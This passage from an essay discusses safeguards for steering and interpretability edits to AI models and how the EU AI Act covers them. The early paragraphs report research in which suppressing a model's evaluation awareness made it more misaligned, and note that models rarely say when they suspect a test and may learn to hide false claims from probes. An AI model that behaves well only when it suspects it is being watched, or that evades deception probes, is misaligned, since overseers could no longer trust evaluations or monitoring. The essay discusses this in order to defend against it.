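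Anthropic used the method on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, before releasing it in 2025. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic's researchers found that the model's evaluation awareness increased late in training, and that SAE features related to evaluations became active more often. They steered the model along these features, and along vectors made by contrasting statements that a scenario was real with statements that it was fictional. With steering, its responses mentioned less often that it might be in a test. In some cases, they were also more often misaligned, meaning that they went against the developers' intentions.

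This result is worrying because it suggests that some of the model's good behaviour depended on suspecting a test. But edits in random directions can also weaken refusals, so some of the bad behaviour might come from the disturbance itself and have nothing to do with awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, presents similar results as consistent with the worrying explanation but acknowledges open questions about causality.

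Comparing an edit with random vectors of the same strength helps to separate the effect of the intended change from the effect of disturbing the model at all. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 of 100 scenarios without an edit, in 12 with its test awareness suppressed, and in 3 with a random vector. Most of the increase would then seem to come from the loss of awareness. If the model also misbehaved in 12 scenarios with the random vector, the test would provide very little evidence about the role of awareness. The comparison needs many random vectors because their effects vary.

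Other research supports continuing such tests. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering test awareness can change how often a model complies with harmful requests. It also cites earlier evidence that further training may teach a model to hide its intentions instead of preventing misbehaviour, which is a reason to prefer temporary steering.

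Researchers can't rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that, in scenarios designed to tempt AI agents into misbehaving, most of the open-weight models it surveyed almost never said they were in a test. A monitor that only reads the output would miss any awareness the model didn't state, so researchers also need to read the activations. The paper also found that removing system prompt instructions that asked the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated the awareness, even in capable models. Researchers should try that first, since changing a prompt requires no special access and avoids the side effects of steering.

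A public product should block edits that suppress test awareness. Customers gain nothing from them, and the model may behave worse as a result.

### Products with sliders

A customer who moves a slider usually knows less about the risk than the company does. Asking the customer to confirm a setting makes little sense when the company could have measured the risk beforehand, especially since people tend to click past warnings they see often. The company should test a range of settings before release and block any setting outside it.

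Testing every combination of slider settings is practical if there are only a few sliders. Five sliders with five positions each give 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations. Testing each on 100 harmful prompts requires 312,500 answers, which a company with its own servers could generate. Ten such sliders give almost 9.8 million combinations, and testing them all would require nearly a billion answers. A company that wants to offer more choice could let customers use only a few sliders at a time, or sell a set of tested presets.

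If the company also wants to use features to watch for dangerous content, it shouldn't assume that the SAE behind its sliders is good at this. Goodfire found that steering works better with narrow, sparse SAEs near the middle of a model, while detection is likely to benefit from broader ones at earlier or later layers.

A product that customers can build on needs a further safeguard. If a shop steers a chatbot and puts it on its website, the shop's visitors never see the slider or its warnings, so the company offering the product should filter the chatbot's output wherever it appears.

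### A fixed edit for every user

A developer who builds one edit into a product has far fewer combinations to test than someone experimenting with sliders, and can take as long as necessary before release. The developer therefore has little excuse for skipping thorough tests that would annoy the experimenter. The developer should also check whether an edit is needed, since a plain instruction worked better than steering in the Eiffel Tower experiment.

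An edit to a deployed model reaches every user, so a second person should approve it, and the developer should release it to a small share of users at first.

Developers can increasingly use interpretability tools to make lasting edits to a model. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of training a model on many texts in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. The training improves the model's arithmetic but also teaches it to talk like a pirate all the time. Goodfire breaks each training update down into its effects on different features, and wants to let developers keep the arithmetic and discard the pirate speech.

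Developers can train a model using a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations to detect, for example, false claims. A well-known danger is that the model may learn to keep making false claims in ways the probe doesn't detect. Goodfire tries to prevent this by running the probe on a frozen copy of the model, which doesn't change during training. The company reports that this reduced false claims and that the probe still detected them in the trained model. These results are encouraging, but Goodfire sells the technology, and a probe for deliberate deception might not remain as reliable.

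Goodfire also suggests training with one set of interpretability techniques and testing with another. Developers should do this for any fixed edit. If they use the same SAE to make the edit and to test it, a flaw in the SAE could affect both.

### What the safeguards cost

The most visible drawback of pre-checks is delay. A pre-check might require 20 answers of 200 tokens each from a model that generates 50 tokens a second. Generating the answers one after another would take 80 seconds, so a researcher who tries 200 edits would wait almost four and a half hours. If the server can generate all 20 simultaneously without slowing down, each check takes 4 seconds and the total falls to about 13 minutes. A service should probably not require pre-checks for private research unless it can generate the answers simultaneously.

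Vetting users also takes time, and the delay affects some researchers more than others. A week's wait is 2% of a year-long project but a quarter of a student's month-long one. Staff at a large laboratory may not have to wait at all. To reduce delays, a service could give everyone immediate access to small models and vet only those who want the largest.

Strict rules can also prevent the research that shows why they are needed. Korznikov and colleagues could not have finished their experiment on a service that blocked every edit that made a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, and other developers would know less about the danger. People whose work depends on harmful edits need an exception, and the model's developer shouldn't be the only one who can grant it.

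Logs also reduce users' privacy somewhat. In a product, this loss is usually worth accepting, since customers who receive a harmful answer have an interest in finding out why. For private research on a small model, the benefit of logging full conversations rarely justifies the intrusion. The decision is harder when an outside researcher looks for faults in a developer's best model, which is powerful enough to need a complete log. An independent body could hold that log and open it only after an incident.

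### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that applies to AI systems and models sold or used in the EU, has rules on logging, stopping and modifying AI systems. These rules may cover edits to a model's internals. The strictest rules in the Act apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it for professional purposes.

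*Article 12*, *Article 14*, *Article 19*, *Article 25* and *Article 26* together create these duties for high-risk systems. RGPD reproduces *Article 19*, which also covers logs, and the European Commission publishes the other four online.

| Article | Who has the duty | What the duty is |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life |
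| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it, override it and stop it safely |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 25 | Anyone who substantially modifies the system | Take over the provider's duties |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

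None of these duties applies yet, because an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (EUR-Lex, 2026), postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for uses such as employment and credit assessment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products. The new dates cover Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain all five articles (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*).

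Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs to cover events that help to identify risks or a substantial modification. An edit that could affect the system's safety seems to qualify, although the article doesn't mention edits. It doesn't list prompts or replies either, so a provider may be able to log how each edit was made without storing every conversation. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that technical records alone are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many failures come from unclear responsibility or poor oversight. On that view, which courts don't have to accept, a log of edits should include confirmations and approvals.

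Under the six-month minimum, an operator could not delete a high-risk system's event log after 30 days. Data protection law can override that minimum, so an operator whose logs contain personal details needs legal advice on both requirements.

Article 14 mentions a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. A switch that removes edits but leaves the model running is useful, but it doesn't halt the system, so a high-risk system would probably need a stop control as well. Under Article 26, deployers must suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk. Returning to the approved baseline might not satisfy that duty unless the deployer could show that the baseline was free of the problem.

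Article 14 contains no general rule that a second person must approve an edit, so on this point the law requires less than good practice does. It requires two people to verify a result only when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, and even then it allows exceptions.

### When an edit counts as a substantial modification

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment, the process of showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect whether the system meets those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider had it assessed.

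Suppose an employer buys a system that ranks job applicants and explains its rankings. If the provider included a "formal writing" slider and assessed its whole range, moving the slider within that range shouldn't give the employer the provider's legal duties. If the employer uploads its own vector and the rankings become less accurate, that edit might. Providers therefore have a legal reason, as well as a safety one, to test sliders in advance and enforce hard limits.

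When this happens, the original provider must help the new one. Since the 2026 amendment, that help explicitly includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. A company can avoid the obligation by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and many sellers of steering tools will probably do so.

The boundary remains uncertain. In June, the Commission's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

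### The compute test for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind most chatbots. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. They raise the question of when someone who edits another company's model becomes the provider of a new one.

Under European Commission guidelines (2025), this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The indicative threshold is a change that uses more than one third of the computing used to train the original. Someone who doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it should instead use one third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) for a model with systemic risk,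 or one third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

Nearly all steering falls far below this. Suppose a model learned from 10 trillion tokens, and a developer makes a steering vector by running the model on 1,000 pairs of passages, each 200 tokens long. The passages contain 400,000 tokens in total. Even if each token took as much computing as it would in training, the share would be

400,000 / 10,000,000,000,000 = 0.000004%

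The threshold is more than 8 million times higher. Running the model on a billion tokens to train an SAE would still use only 0.01% of the threshold, not counting the compute for training the SAE itself.

The amount of computing an edit takes is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Xiong and colleagues' compliance edit badly weakened Llama 3 8B's refusals, and such a vector takes very little computing to make. If someone made a similar edit to a much more capable model, it could conceivably change the model's systemic risk significantly while staying far below the threshold. The guidelines call the threshold indicative, so that person could still be treated as a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the threshold more firmly, as the point at which modifiers become providers, but notes that the guidelines aren't binding and that each case needs its own assessment. The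 Commission also says its approach may change as technology develops.

A customer who uses a steering API may not count as the one modifying the model. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor, and the company hosting the model keeps that control. A company that edits its own model remains its provider. If the model has systemic risk, the company must assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life, which would include the effects of its edits.

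### Settings that the rules don't reach

A person who steers a model at home for purely personal reasons has no deployer's duties under the Act. The Act also excludes AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university group that makes an edited model only for its experiments could probably rely on this exclusion, but not if it offered the same model as a commercial service.

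The five articles mostly don't apply to public research sites because their systems aren't high-risk. The Act also exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency rules.

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Internal work can still be covered, because the Commission regards a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service. The Commission also considers a general-purpose model's life to begin with its main training run. Work exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes is outside the Act.

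The largest gap is in ordinary products. A general chatbot with a "formal writing" slider is probably not high-risk, so none of the five articles would require its maker to log the edits or provide a stop button. The same is true of a fixed edit made by the developer, even if millions of people use the chatbot.
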